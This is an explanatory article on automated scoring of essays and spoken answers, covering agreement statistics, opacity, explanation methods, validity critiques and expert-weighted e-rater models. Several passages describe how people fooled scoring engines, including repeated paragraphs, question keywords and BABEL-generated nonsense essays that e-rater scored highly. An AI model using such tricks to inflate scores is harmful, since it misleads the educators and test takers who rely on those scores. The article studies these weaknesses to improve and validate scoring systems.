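# Opaque scoring models in educational testing and the methods for explaining their scores

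## How does a computer score a written or spoken answer, and what is hidden when it does?

Automated scoring is the use of a computer program to mark answers that test takers compose themselves, such as an essay, a sentence about a reading passage or a minute of recorded speech. These answers are called constructed responses. Multiple-choice answers can be checked against a key, but constructed responses require a judgement of quality, which only people could make for most of the history of testing. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) dates the first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, to 1966 and the start of work on short written answers to the 1990s. Automated scoring has been contentious throughout. In the preface to Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*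 (2023), Henry Braun, who helped to set up research on essay scoring at the American testing organisation ETS, recalls "concerns and even outrage" from its beginnings. A recurring complaint is that nobody can say why the program gave an answer a particular mark.

Large testing programmes still depend on these engines. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that an engine gives the first mark to open-ended answers on Texas's state school tests, and people review about a quarter of them. A state spokesperson put the extra cost of marking essays by hand at $15 million to $20 million a year. Schools' requests to re-mark reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Human re-markers raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, and a computer had originally given 58% of those. The engine marks roughly three quarters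 of all answers alone, so 58% is less than its share, and schools do not pick answers to challenge at random. These figures therefore do not show that the engine marks worse than people do.

English-language tests also use computer scoring. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements*, ETS's own engine, trained on human ratings, scores the speaking and writing sections of the 2026 TOEFL. According to *2026 TOEFL iBT*, Sabancı University's notice on the changes, human raters score those sections alongside the engine.

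### From rubric to score

Computer scoring imitates human markers, who work from a rubric, the written criteria for each mark. The Texas rubric for essays offers up to three points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to two for language conventions. Many other tests ask for a single holistic score, one number for the overall quality of the answer. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how markers learn to apply such criteria. Teachers meet to agree on scores for sample answers, which then serve as "anchors", or examples of each mark. New scorers study the anchors, practise on further answers and must pass a qualifying set before they mark real ones. The aim is to measure the construct, which is the knowledge, skill or ability that the test's makers are interested in. The rubric is their attempt to connect the construct,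 which nobody can observe directly, to the answers that markers see.

The machine's training is simpler to describe. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, set out the procedure that most essay engines share:

1. Human readers mark a training sample, typically of up to several hundred answers.
2. A program computes features from each answer, meaning numbers such as the rate of grammar errors, and finds the combination of features and weights that best predicts the human marks.
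3. The developers check the resulting model on a second sample of marked answers.
4. The model scores new answers.

The third step guards against overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable numbers fits the quirks of the answers it was trained on and then scores other people's answers poorly. ETS (2024) describes much the same sequence for the TOEFL, with a pilot test and a fairness review before the engine goes into use.

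Samples have grown since 2007. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas built its system from 3,000 answers that people had marked in two rounds, then cut its temporary scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical report on the reading and writing tests, describes how the contractor, Cambium Assessment, used 70% of the marked answers to fit its models, 15% to combine them and 15% to test the result. During the testing period, Cambium refitted the models on fresh human marks and rescored everything.

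Of 9.69 million answers that spring, about 72% kept the engine's score with no human mark. The others went to people for one of three reasons: a random check, an oddity such as vocabulary absent from the training answers, or a low estimated chance that the engine's mark would match a human's. When a person marked an answer, that mark counted. A few fixed rules ran alongside the models. One gave a zero, without human review, to any essay of eight words or fewer, which applied to 9.6% of third-grade essays. Anybody can read that rule and see how it applied to a given child, which is not true of the models.

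### How developers measure agreement

To check a model, developers compare its marks with human marks on answers it has not processed before. The simplest measure is the percentage of marks that match exactly. It treats a near miss and a wild miss alike, and it gives credit for matches that would occur by luck. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both faults:

QWK = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ expected squared disagreement)

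Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two marks. Expected disagreement is what that average would be if the machine gave out the same marks in random order. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a human and a machine each score ten answers from 0 to 2. The human gives three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. The machine gives the same score as the human on eight answers, but gives a 2 to one the human scored 1 and a 0 to one the human scored 2.

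| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Human: 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Human: 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The one-mark error contributes 1² = 1 and the two-mark error 2² = 4, so observed disagreement across the 10 answers is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50. Expected disagreement is calculated from how often each pair of marks would occur by chance. The human scores 30% of answers as 2 and the machine scores 40% as 0, so chance would pair those marks on 12% of answers. Their squared difference is 4, which adds 0.12 × 4 = 0.48. The opposite pairing, human 0 with machine 2, adds 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, and the four pairings that differ by one mark add a total of 0.46. Expected disagreement is therefore 1.30, and QWK is 1 − 0.50 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.62, although 80% of the marks match. If the machine had given a 1 instead of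 a 0 to the answer with the two-mark error, the match rate would still be 80%, but QWK would be about 0.83.

Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari, in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's book, give two common thresholds. An engine's QWK with human markers should exceed 0.70, or fall no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. The imaginary engine above fails the first threshold. QWK is calculated only from two sets of marks, so an engine that counted commas would pass if its marks agreed closely enough with the human ones.

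### Four kinds of engine

The oldest engines run a regression on counted features. Project Essay Grade began with about 30, including average sentence length and the number of paragraphs, as stand-ins for qualities it could not measure. The regression finds the weight for each feature that best reproduces the human marks. Suppose a fitted model computes 1.2, plus 0.004 for each word, minus 15 times the number of grammar errors per word. A 300-word essay with six errors gets 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.1, which rounds to 2. Anyone with access to the model could inspect all the features and weights, and the arithmetic for any essay. They could work out that a hundred more words at the same error rate would add 0.4. Real engines have more terms, but the sum has the same form.

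Word-similarity engines score an answer by comparing it with other answers. The Intelligent Essay Assessor, which researchers at the University of Colorado created in the 1990s, uses latent semantic analysis. The program records which words occur in which documents across a body of relevant texts, such as textbooks on the subject, and compresses that table into a smaller "semantic space" where words used in similar contexts lie close together. It then places each new essay in the space and compares it with essays that people have already marked. As Ben-Simon and Bennett explain, a regression on human marks combines the resulting content score with scores for style and mechanics. An inspector could see how much each score weighs, and could find and read the marked essays nearest to a given one. The axes of the space are harder to interpret because the compression doesn't label them, so the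 program gives closeness as a number without describing it in terms of what the student wrote.

Neural networks can score answers without hand-built features. Developers start with a network that has learned general patterns of language by predicting missing or next words in a large collection of text. The usual example is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. Developers replace the final layer, which predicted words, with one that predicts a score, then train the whole network on marked answers, a step called fine-tuning. Lottridge and colleagues report that fine-tuned models agreed more closely with human marks than an open-source feature engine did on a public set of American school essays. The average QWK with the human marks was 0.70 for the feature engine, 0.76 for a fine-tuned BERT, and 0.80 for BERT with hand-built features, compared with 0.74 between human markers.

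A person with the files could print every number in such a network, but there are millions of them and none stands for grammar or organisation. The input is easier to examine. Many of these networks accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 692 of the 1,783 answers to one question in that same set exceeded the limit. Unless the developers split up long essays, the text past the limit has no effect on the score.

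The newest approach is to prompt a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The developer sends it the rubric, the answer and an instruction to return a score, perhaps with two or three marked examples. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) points out that, unlike in earlier approaches, nothing explicitly ties the model's output to human marks without fine-tuning. The people who use the model often know little about its training data, since another company built it. They can inspect the prompt, the settings (such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies) and whatever the model writes alongside the score. They can also submit the same answer twice and see whether the score changes.

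Casabianca and colleagues rank scoring methods from most to least transparent, with a trained human using a rubric first and prompted models last. Ranking the human first seems generous. Yaneva and von Davier ask in their preface whether human scores are interpretable at all, or whether people and machines both carry out the same scoring intent imperfectly. Still, one can ask a human marker to defend a mark by pointing to the rubric, and a supervisor can overrule the defence.

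### Three reasons why a score can be opaque

Critics call most of these engines black boxes, but the phrase covers separate problems with separate remedies.

One kind of opacity is secrecy, which a vendor could end by publishing a list of its engine's features. The commercial engines of around 2007 are the clearest case. IntelliMetric, from Vantage Technologies, extracted some 400 features from each set of essays. The company named four broad classes, such as "syntactic/structural" and "mechanics", but did not publish the features themselves. By then the owners of Project Essay Grade did not disclose theirs either, so Ben-Simon and Bennett could not tell how closely its scoring followed any idea of good writing. Secrecy has since eased but not disappeared. The Texas Education Agency's report on its 2024 engine runs to more than 60 pages and gives agreement figures for every question, yet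 it describes the features only in general terms: syntax, spelling, text complexity and "paragraphing quality".

Publishing a scoring engine would do little to explain its scores if the calculation is too complex to follow. BERT's parameters are already public, but a teacher can't learn from them why an essay got a 2. Specialists sometimes misunderstand each other because "black box" can validly refer to either secrecy or complexity. Lottridge and colleagues use it for engines with tightly controlled features, and see it as an advantage of neural networks that outsiders can study the public models they are built on. Bulut and colleagues reserve "true 'black box'" for language models because they have so many parameters.

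The last problem is that the link between the features and the skill may be obscure, even when the features are public and the arithmetic is easy. Ben-Simon and Bennett considered this the central weakness of the essay-scoring engines of their day. Developers usually chose and weighted features because they predicted marks, without a developed theory of writing, and usually fitted a separate model for each essay question. The implicit definition of good writing could therefore differ between questions, and a student who wrote in exactly the same way on two of them might receive different scores.

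A speech recogniser first turns a spoken answer into a transcript with timings. In Yaneva and von Davier's book, Bernstein and Cheng work through a non-native speaker's description of a silent video, which runs to 42 words in 22 seconds. Words per minute is an easy measure to understand, but it also depends on the pace of the video and on whether the speaker is timid, and neither is part of proficiency in English.

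A single product can have several of these problems. IntelliMetric reported separate scores for qualities such as organisation and mechanics, but it used every class of feature to calculate each score. A student with a low mark for mechanics could not conclude that the problem was spelling or punctuation, and a published list of 400 features would not have changed that.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

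Developers can respond in two broad ways. They can build an interpretable model, whose calculation a person can read and follow. The three-term sum above is an example, and its score can be explained by showing the working. Or they can keep a complex model and produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the score that comes from a separate method after training. Such a method might delete words from an answer one at a time and record how the score changes, or use Shapley values to divide the score among the features. Because this explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model.

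An explanation of a score can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the score. Suppose the writer of the 300-word essay receives the comment "clear ideas, with some grammatical slips". A teacher who reads the essay may well agree, yet the model contains no term for ideas, and 1.2 of the essay's 2.1 points came from its length. Most teachers would find the faithful explanation, "you wrote 300 words", absurd, and their reaction is useful because it exposes a fault in the model that the comment hides.

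A test of whether an explanation is plausible to people can be mistaken for a test of whether it is faithful to the model. Lottridge and colleagues report a study of crisis alerts, which flag worrying passages in students' writing. The researchers compared the words that two post-hoc methods identified as the cause of an alert with the words that human annotators picked. On a chance-corrected scale, the two humans agreed at 0.71, while the methods agreed with the humans at only 0.22 and 0.37. Lottridge and colleagues expect the match to improve as the methods do. But a better match would make the highlighted words more plausible, not necessarily more faithful. If the model did respond to the odd words that the methods picked out, the methods were faithful despite their low agreement with the humans.

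## Why is agreement with human markers not enough?

Ellis Page, the creator of Project Essay Grade, accepted that a computer could not measure good writing directly. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020), an MIT critic of machine scoring, quotes Page's 1966 account of the problem. Page called the qualities that teachers care about "trins", for intrinsic variables, and their measurable stand-ins "proxes". Diction, for example, is a trin. A computer could not tell whether a word was apt, but it could calculate the proportion of an essay's words missing from a list of common ones, and Page reasoned that students with better diction would probably use rarer words. All the program's features were proxes. Page reported that its marks were nonetheless indistinguishable from human marks, and such agreement became the usual evidence that automated essay scoring worked.

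In 1995, Page and Petersen sorted critics' complaints about automated essay scoring into three objections. Attali and Burstein restate these objections and try to answer them in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* (2006). Both worked for ETS, which owns the scoring engine e-rater, so they had a stake in the answers.

The humanistic objection is that computer judgements should be rejected outright because a computer will never understand or appreciate an essay as a person does. Attali and Burstein think this may be the hardest objection to answer. They expect better systems and better research to win people over. They also point out that a high-stakes test can include a human rating of every essay, as the business school admission test GMAT did, though this accommodates the objection more than it answers it.

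The defensive objection is that the computer works only when students write in good faith, and that a playful or hostile student could fool it. Attali and Burstein knew of only one published study that had tested this directly, and they called for more.

The construct objection is that proxes are not what matters in an essay. Attali and Burstein reply that programs have begun to give students specific suggestions for improvement instead of canned comments, which they take as evidence that the gap between proxes and trins is shrinking. But specific feedback only shows what a program can detect. A program could detect a missing thesis statement and give it almost no weight in the score. Settling the objection requires finding out what the score depends on.

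### How well a word count would do

Attali and Burstein also make the best-known argument against relying on agreement. Researchers had commonly found that a program that considered only essay length could agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agreed with each other. Nobody would accept such a program as a measure of writing. Since it can come close to the usual standard of agreement between markers, meeting that standard is weak evidence that an engine measures writing.

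Word count predicts human markers' scores well because longer student essays ordinarily tend to be better. Perelman compares such proxies to a library in a private house. Its owner is probably well read, but interior decorators can also buy books by the foot. Length can also mislead when a good text is short. Mark Shermis, a prominent advocate of machine scoring, reported that when he ran Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early engines, it received only 2s and 3s.

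Developers can't solve the problem by raising agreement further. Attali and Burstein point out that the unreliability of human marks limits how closely anything else can match them, though the limit is looser than they imply. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two readers' marks correlate at 0.74, a perfectly reliable measure of the same quality could correlate with one reader's marks at √0.74, or about 0.86. An engine can therefore agree with a reader more closely than a second reader does, because its scores are more consistent. This helps to explain how engines built on BERT could agree with human markers more closely than the markers agreed with each other, but such agreement doesn't show that BERT judges writing better than they do.

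### Other ways to validate a score

Attali and Burstein, following Yang and others, divide validity research into three approaches. Most studies compare machine and human marks on the same essays. A few compare machine marks with outside measures of writing ability. The rarest kind examines the scoring process itself to see what raises the mark and by how much.

Comparisons of machine marks with outside measures of writing ability have given mixed results. IntelliMetric's marks correlated with multiple-choice writing tests and teachers' judgements about as well as human marks did. In an ETS study of e-rater, about 1,700 prospective graduate students from 26 American colleges and universities each wrote two essays, and the researchers compared the marks with indicators such as samples of coursework and the students' opinions of their own writing. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research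 Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, an ETS collection on the American graduate admission test, report that one human rating combined with e-rater's correlated with these indicators almost as well as two human ratings did. The National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring, emphasises in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013) that in the same study e-rater's marks alone correlated less well than human marks, and that both correlations were low. The two accounts are compatible because a human reader contributed half of the combined rating.

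Attali and Burstein preferred to compare a student's marks on different essay questions, which earlier researchers had overlooked. E-rater was more reliable than human markers by that test, and its marks correlated almost perfectly with theirs after correction for unreliability. This is better evidence than agreement on a single essay, but scoring by word count might also pass the test, because people who write at length on one topic probably do so on the next.

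Studies of the scoring process could rule that out. Attali and Burstein say such studies are rare because developers usually select an engine's features statistically, and separately for each essay question. In the first version of e-rater, only four features appeared regularly across the models for different questions, and the others varied greatly, so even a researcher with full access could not have said what an e-rater score meant in general. Attali and Burstein responded with a new version that used a small, fixed set of named features.

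Bennett and Bejar warned in 1998 against treating human ratings as the criterion for automated scoring, because human raters are highly fallible, especially with essays. Suppose tired markers mark long essays too generously. A developer who compares a model that rewards length with one that ignores it will find that the first agrees better with the marks and will keep it.

ETS's later work on the graduate admission test shows that overall agreement can hide a large difference for one group. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average marks to most groups of test takers, but e-rater marked essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than people did. There was no such gap for Taiwan. Researchers looking for causes found signs that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, tended to overvalue long essays and occasionally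 undervalued content. Perelman also quotes ETS researchers suggesting that coaching schools had taught students to memorise long, well-formed passages that human raters would recognise as slightly off the topic. ETS responded by using e-rater on this test only to check the human rater's mark. If the two marks differ, a second person reads the essay, and the final score comes entirely from people.

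### Essays written to fool the engine

ETS itself tested the defensive objection. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would mark higher or lower than the essays deserved. The specialists found it easier to raise a mark than to lower one. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, 26 of 30 predictions that e-rater would mark too high came true, compared with 10 of 24 that it would mark too low. According to NCTE, two human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, while e-rater came within a point of the readers on only 65%.

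One successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to use key phrases from the question while agreeing with its claim instead of analysing it. Essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored lower than they deserved, presumably because they lacked the features e-rater uses as proxies for quality. The writers were trying to fool e-rater, so the 65% doesn't estimate its performance on normal essays. But agreement figures from normal essays could not have revealed the weakness, because few students submit the same paragraph over and over. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not score essays accurately as the only scorer in a high-stakes test. ETS later added flags that send repetitive essays to human markers.

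Perelman went further in 2014 by testing essays generated by a program. With three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard, he built BABEL, which turns one to three keywords into pages of grammatical-looking nonsense. One essay begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Perelman submitted 38 such essays to ETS's paid practice service for the graduate admission test, where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. All got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the service's limit of 1,000.

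BABEL's designers relied largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published, so openness made the engine easier to fool. Some testing companies might take this as a reason for secrecy, but it is also a reason to use better features. If an engine measured clear reasoning, a student who knew that could raise their score only by reasoning clearly.

ETS researchers responded by developing a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) found in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that an engine could flag BABEL's output without adversely affecting a large set of good-faith essays, though they acknowledged that this was only one type of gaming. Perelman thinks the detector misses the point, because no student could run BABEL in an exam room. Students could still pad their essays and memorise long, rare words, though it is less clear how much this would raise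 their marks. Another ETS study found only a modest rise in marks after replacing words with longer, rarer ones, but it changed just 5% of the words in each essay.

On the real admission test, a person reads every essay, so BABEL's essays would have had to fool a human as well. The experiment is more worrying for programmes such as Texas's, where no person reads most answers, although the Texas system sends answers with unfamiliar vocabulary to human markers.

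### The 2012 contest

The most publicised case for machine scoring rests on agreement with human markers. Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine companies' engines on about 22,000 essays from six American states, in a study that grew out of a competition sponsored by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. They concluded that automated scoring could produce "scores similar to human scores", as Education Week (2012) reported. Shermis's university went further in a press release, claiming "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

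In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024, reprinted from 2013), Perelman first objects to the essays used. Four of the eight essay sets were short responses that the states had marked for understanding of a text, not writing ability. The prompt for one set asked about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building and came with a list of acceptable answers. Perelman thinks a program could mark that set well by counting key phrases. The organisers had also removed all the paragraph breaks.

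A more technical complaint concerns the yardstick. Shermis and Hamner compared one human reader with the other, but compared the engines with a final mark that the states had derived from the readers. In four sets the final mark was whichever of the two readers' marks was higher. Each reader's average therefore fell below the final average, while an engine trained on final marks could learn to aim high. Perelman's summary of the QWK figures allows a comparison by type of final mark:

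| Essay set | Final mark | Between two humans | Median engine with final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two readers combined | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, ideas and style | First reader only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, conventions | First reader only | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of two | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of two | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Higher of two | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of two | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Two readers combined | 0.72 | 0.77 |
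| 8 | Two readers combined | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Set 2 is the only one in which humans and engines were measured against the same standard, and there the second reader beat all nine engines on both scores. The median engine did better than the human readers in every set that combined two readers' marks. This would be expected even without favouritism, because a combined mark contains less random error than a single reader's and is easier to predict. Among the sets that took the higher mark, the median engine did better in half and the human readers in the other half, so taking the higher mark, the feature Perelman criticises most, may not have had the largest effect.

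Perelman's counts are not entirely fair to the engines either. The human readers did at least as well as the best engine on exact matches in seven of the nine rows. But in set 1, for example, the readers used a scale from 1 to 6, while the engines had to match the exact sum of two readers' scores, on a scale from 2 to 12.

Shermis and Hamner's cautious word "similar" is defensible for the better engines on QWK, but "virtually identical" is not. They reported no tests of statistical significance. Perelman cites a press report in which Shermis said that major vendors had agreed to take part only if no such tests were done. Even a perfectly fair contest would not have answered the construct objection, because none of these figures shows what the engines responded to.

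### Are human markers any less opaque?

Defenders of machine scoring can reply that nobody can see how a human marker reaches a score either. Aull (2024), in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, gathers evidence for this from earlier research. Typical raters undervalue essays in non-standard English even when a standard version would say the same thing. They also disagree about when a choice of style is an error, and the task affects how far they agree. NCTE complains that testing programmes train people to mark like computers, for instance by telling them not to judge whether an essay's facts are accurate. This complaint partly helps the defenders, but if it is true, high agreement with human markers partly reflects how narrowly those people were marking.

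The reply is a poor defence of an unexplained engine, though it is a good argument against treating human marks as the truth, and one that Bennett and Bejar had already made. An engine trained on human marks can inherit any bias the markers share and add shortcuts of its own. It then applies the same quirks to everybody, while one marker's quirk affects only the essays that marker reads, and a second reader may catch it.

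Engines are easier to test than human markers. A researcher can change a phrase in an essay, resubmit it and repeat this a thousand times, while a person would remember the essay and get bored. The owners of an engine can therefore learn more about its marking than an examiner could about a colleague's, and they have less excuse for not investigating it.

### What researchers found in 2026

Newer engines raise the same difficulty. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) reports a test of eleven of them on a physics question. The question asked why an astronaut who has lost radio contact on a spacewalk cannot hear a fellow astronaut shouting until their helmets touch. The 116 answers, written in German by ninth-grade students in Hamburg, averaged 35 words. An expert had marked each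 answer from 0 to 2 for understanding and, separately, from 0 to 4 for the quality of its vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling and punctuation.

Nine of the engines combined a language model that turns text into numbers with a statistical classifier trained on the expert's marks. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which received the marking scheme in a prompt and scored every answer ten times. Agreement with the expert ranged from 67% to 78%. Feser and Tschisgale then checked whether the errors had a pattern. They controlled for the expert's mark for understanding, because an engine cannot score an answer worth 0 too low or one worth 2 too high.

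All eleven engines were more likely to undermark answers written in weaker language. A one-point drop in language quality was associated with 1.3 to 3.9 times the odds of undermarking, depending on the engine. If an answer had a 10% chance of getting too low a mark and a 90% chance of getting the right one, that drop would raise the chance of too low a mark to about 13% at the bottom of the range and 30% at the top. The relationship was statistically significant for five engines and narrowly missed significance for two more. All eleven marked the same 116 answers to one question, so finding the same pattern in each is weaker evidence than finding it in eleven separate studies. Earlier research found a similar bias in science teachers, so a human check might not catch the undermarking.

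Feser and Tschisgale studied answers that varied naturally, and they call for experiments that change the language while keeping the understanding constant. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes roughly this kind of experiment, with 180 responses in mathematics, programming and essay writing. Language models took marks off for non-native phrasing even when the content was just as correct. The size of the bias varied by subject, and prompting the models to ignore style did not remove it.

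The meta-analysis *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pools 890 QWK figures from published studies in which language models marked the same ten short-answer school questions in science and reading. Agreement was lower on the reading questions in all seven versions of the analysis. It was also lower for GPT-style models, which learn by predicting the next word, than for models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a word. The second result is less certain because one version showed no clear difference and three were borderline. Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of the effects.

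The models did not reliably do worse on questions where human markers found it hard to agree. The analysis covered only ten questions, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. Hardy's account of the selection is also muddled, since Hardy counts nine eligible studies, excludes three and then refers to eight. The prompted models Hardy discusses go up to GPT-4.1, so current models may do better.

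Published agreement figures may also make the field's results look better than they are. Hardy found that the great majority of papers using this set of ten questions either left out QWK or did not report it for every question, and accuses researchers of hiding bad results. The pattern is suspicious, though some researchers may have had ordinary reasons for choosing another measure.

Examining a model's errors can reveal problems that an agreement score doesn't identify. One reading question asked students to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human markers agreed almost perfectly, with a QWK of 0.97. The best published model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 only 0.50. When Hardy repeated some of the experiments, the models often accepted "frustrated" or "helping" as traits, although these describe a passing emotion and an action. More detailed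 instructions, the full story and prompts to reason before scoring made little difference.

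## What happens when experts choose the features and the weights?

ETS made the first serious attempt to make an opaque scoring model understandable by rebuilding its own, e-rater. Version 1 of e-rater computed about 60 features from each essay, including some rarely discussed in classrooms, such as the number of subjunctive auxiliary verbs. For each essay question, a procedure called stepwise regression picked the features, usually 8 to 12, that best predicted the human marks.

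Version 2, which followed in 2003, used a fixed set that ETS chose for its connection to qualities that writing teachers recognise. Attali and Burstein (2005), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater v.2.0*, introduced 12 features, which fall into five groups:

| Group | What the program computed |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | Four error rates per word. "Style" errors included repeated words, passive sentences, and very long or very short sentences |
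| Organisation and development | How many of eight expected parts the essay contained, and the average length of its parts in words |
| Topic | Which mark level's essays had the most similar vocabulary, and how similar the vocabulary was to that of the top-scoring essays |
| Word complexity | How rare the words were, how long they were, and how often the writer repeated them |
| Length | Total number of words |

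A year later Attali and Burstein dropped the word count and the repetition measure, which left ten.

### From features to a score

The features come in different units, so version 2 first standardises them. It subtracts each feature's average from its value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It then multiplies each result by the feature's weight, adds up the products, and rescales the totals to match the average and spread of human marks.

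Suppose a simplified engine weights organisation at 50%, vocabulary at 30% and grammar at 20%. An essay is one standard deviation above average on organisation, average on vocabulary and half a standard deviation below average on grammar. Its total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. If totals have a standard deviation of 0.8, the essay is half a standard deviation above average. If human marks average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, it gets 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 4.1, which rounds to 4. Organisation raised the mark by 0.75 and grammar lowered it by 0.15. A teacher could check both figures with a calculator.

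The weights can come from a regression on human marks or from somebody's judgement. Attali and Burstein give several reasons to distrust regression. Because writing features overlap, a regression may reverse a feature's sign from one essay question to the next, so that the same quality raises the mark on one and lowers it on the other. Developers can prevent this by limiting the weights. Such a formula is also hard to explain to the people who use the scores. Regression also bunches marks towards the middle of the scale, which usually improves agreement with human markers. Attali and Burstein gave up that advantage so that e-rater's marks would be as spread out as a person's.

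### One set of weights for every test

Relying on expert judgement would be hard to justify if it made the marks much worse. Attali and Burstein tested this on more than 25,000 essays from ten programmes, covering school essays from sixth to twelfth grade, the GMAT and the TOEFL. They compared weights fitted separately to each of 64 essay questions with a single fixed set. Scores from the fixed weights agreed with human markers' scores about as well. On sixth-grade essays, the chance-corrected agreement was 0.33 with fixed weights and 0.31 with fitted ones. On the GMAT's argument questions, it was 0.32 with both.

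The fixed weights were also the reason e-rater did well when Attali and Burstein compared students' marks on different questions. For nearly 2,000 school students who had written two essays, the two e-rater marks correlated at 0.59, and the averages of two human readers' marks at 0.58.

The weights matter little when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features correlate at 0.6, and one engine weights them 70% and 30% while another weights them 30% and 70%. The two engines' totals still correlate at 0.92, because a student who does well on one feature usually does well on the other. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a general case for such "improper" formulas in 1979. If quite different weights give similar agreement, then agreement is a poor guide to which weights are right, and a testing programme can choose them on other grounds without losing much agreement.

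But that argument has a gap. Attali and Burstein averaged the fitted weights to get their fixed ones, so their test showed that one formula could serve many essay questions, not that a formula written by experts would work.

### Two committees set the weights

Ben-Simon, of Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation, and Bennett, of ETS, ran that experiment for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American schoolchildren. They used essays from 1,255 eighth-graders, who had each written two on a computer in 2002. Essay 1 asked which single book the student would save for future generations. Essay 2 asked the student to respond to a newspaper article by writing a letter to the principal for or against starting lessons later. Ben-Simon and Bennett built the scoring models on 250 students' essays and tested them on the other 1,005 students' essays.

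The study compared version 1 of e-rater, version 2 with its usual weights, and version 2 with weights from writing experts. The usual weights were mostly statistical, but ETS had fixed the weight for length at 30%, a common default at the time, to keep the formula from relying too heavily on length.

The experts were classroom teachers, state education officials and academics, in two committees of five. *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005), an earlier and longer account of the experiment, describes each committee's one-day meeting. Members first divided 100 points among the five groups of features, knowing only the groups' names. They then learned what the program computed for each group, weighted the individual features, discussed one another's choices and revised them. The researchers averaged the members' final weights. One committee,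 here called the informed committee, also saw e-rater's usual weights before it finished, while the other, the blind committee, never saw them.

These are the average weights for essay 1, in percent:

| | Informed, first | Informed, final | Blind, first | Blind, final | e-rater's usual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13 | 25 | 16 | 23 | 43 |
| Organisation and development | 37 | 24 | 36 | 29 | 14 |
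| Topic | 28 | 19 | 35 | 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Length | 11 | 19 | 4 | 2 | 30 |

The committees' first choices differed by an average of only 4 points per group, while each was about 20 points away from e-rater's usual weights. Those weights based 73% of the mark on language errors and length, which the committees had wanted to give 24% and 20%. The experiment's best argument for readable weights is that ten people who knew about writing could look at the formula and see that it did not reward what they valued. They could not have learned this from an agreement figure, or from IntelliMetric, whose 400 features are undisclosed.

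Both committees moved weight from organisation to grammar when they learned how the features worked, but they moved in opposite directions on length and topic. The informed committee raised length from 11% to 19% and cut topic from 28% to 19%, moving both towards e-rater's weights. The blind committee cut length to 2% and raised topic to 40%. By the end, the committees' weights differed by an average of 10 points per group. The informed committee's weights were now 12 points from e-rater's, while the blind committee's were still 20 points away.

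The obvious explanation is that the informed committee anchored on the statistical weights, which had some authority because they reflected what predicted real markers' decisions. But each condition had only one committee, so the difference could also come from who was on each committee. The procedures also differed in that the blind committee discussed its weights for the five groups before learning about the features, while the informed committee did not.

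The formula was readable, but it did not express a consensus about good writing, because its weights were averages of widely differing opinions. In the informed committee, the final weights for length on essay 1 ranged from 10% to 40%. In the blind committee, the weights ranged from 0% to 50% for organisation and development, from 20% to 55% for topic, and from 10% to 50% for grammar and the features grouped with it. The blind committee had only five members, so replacing the one who gave organisation 0% with another who gave it 50% would have raised the average weight by 10 points.

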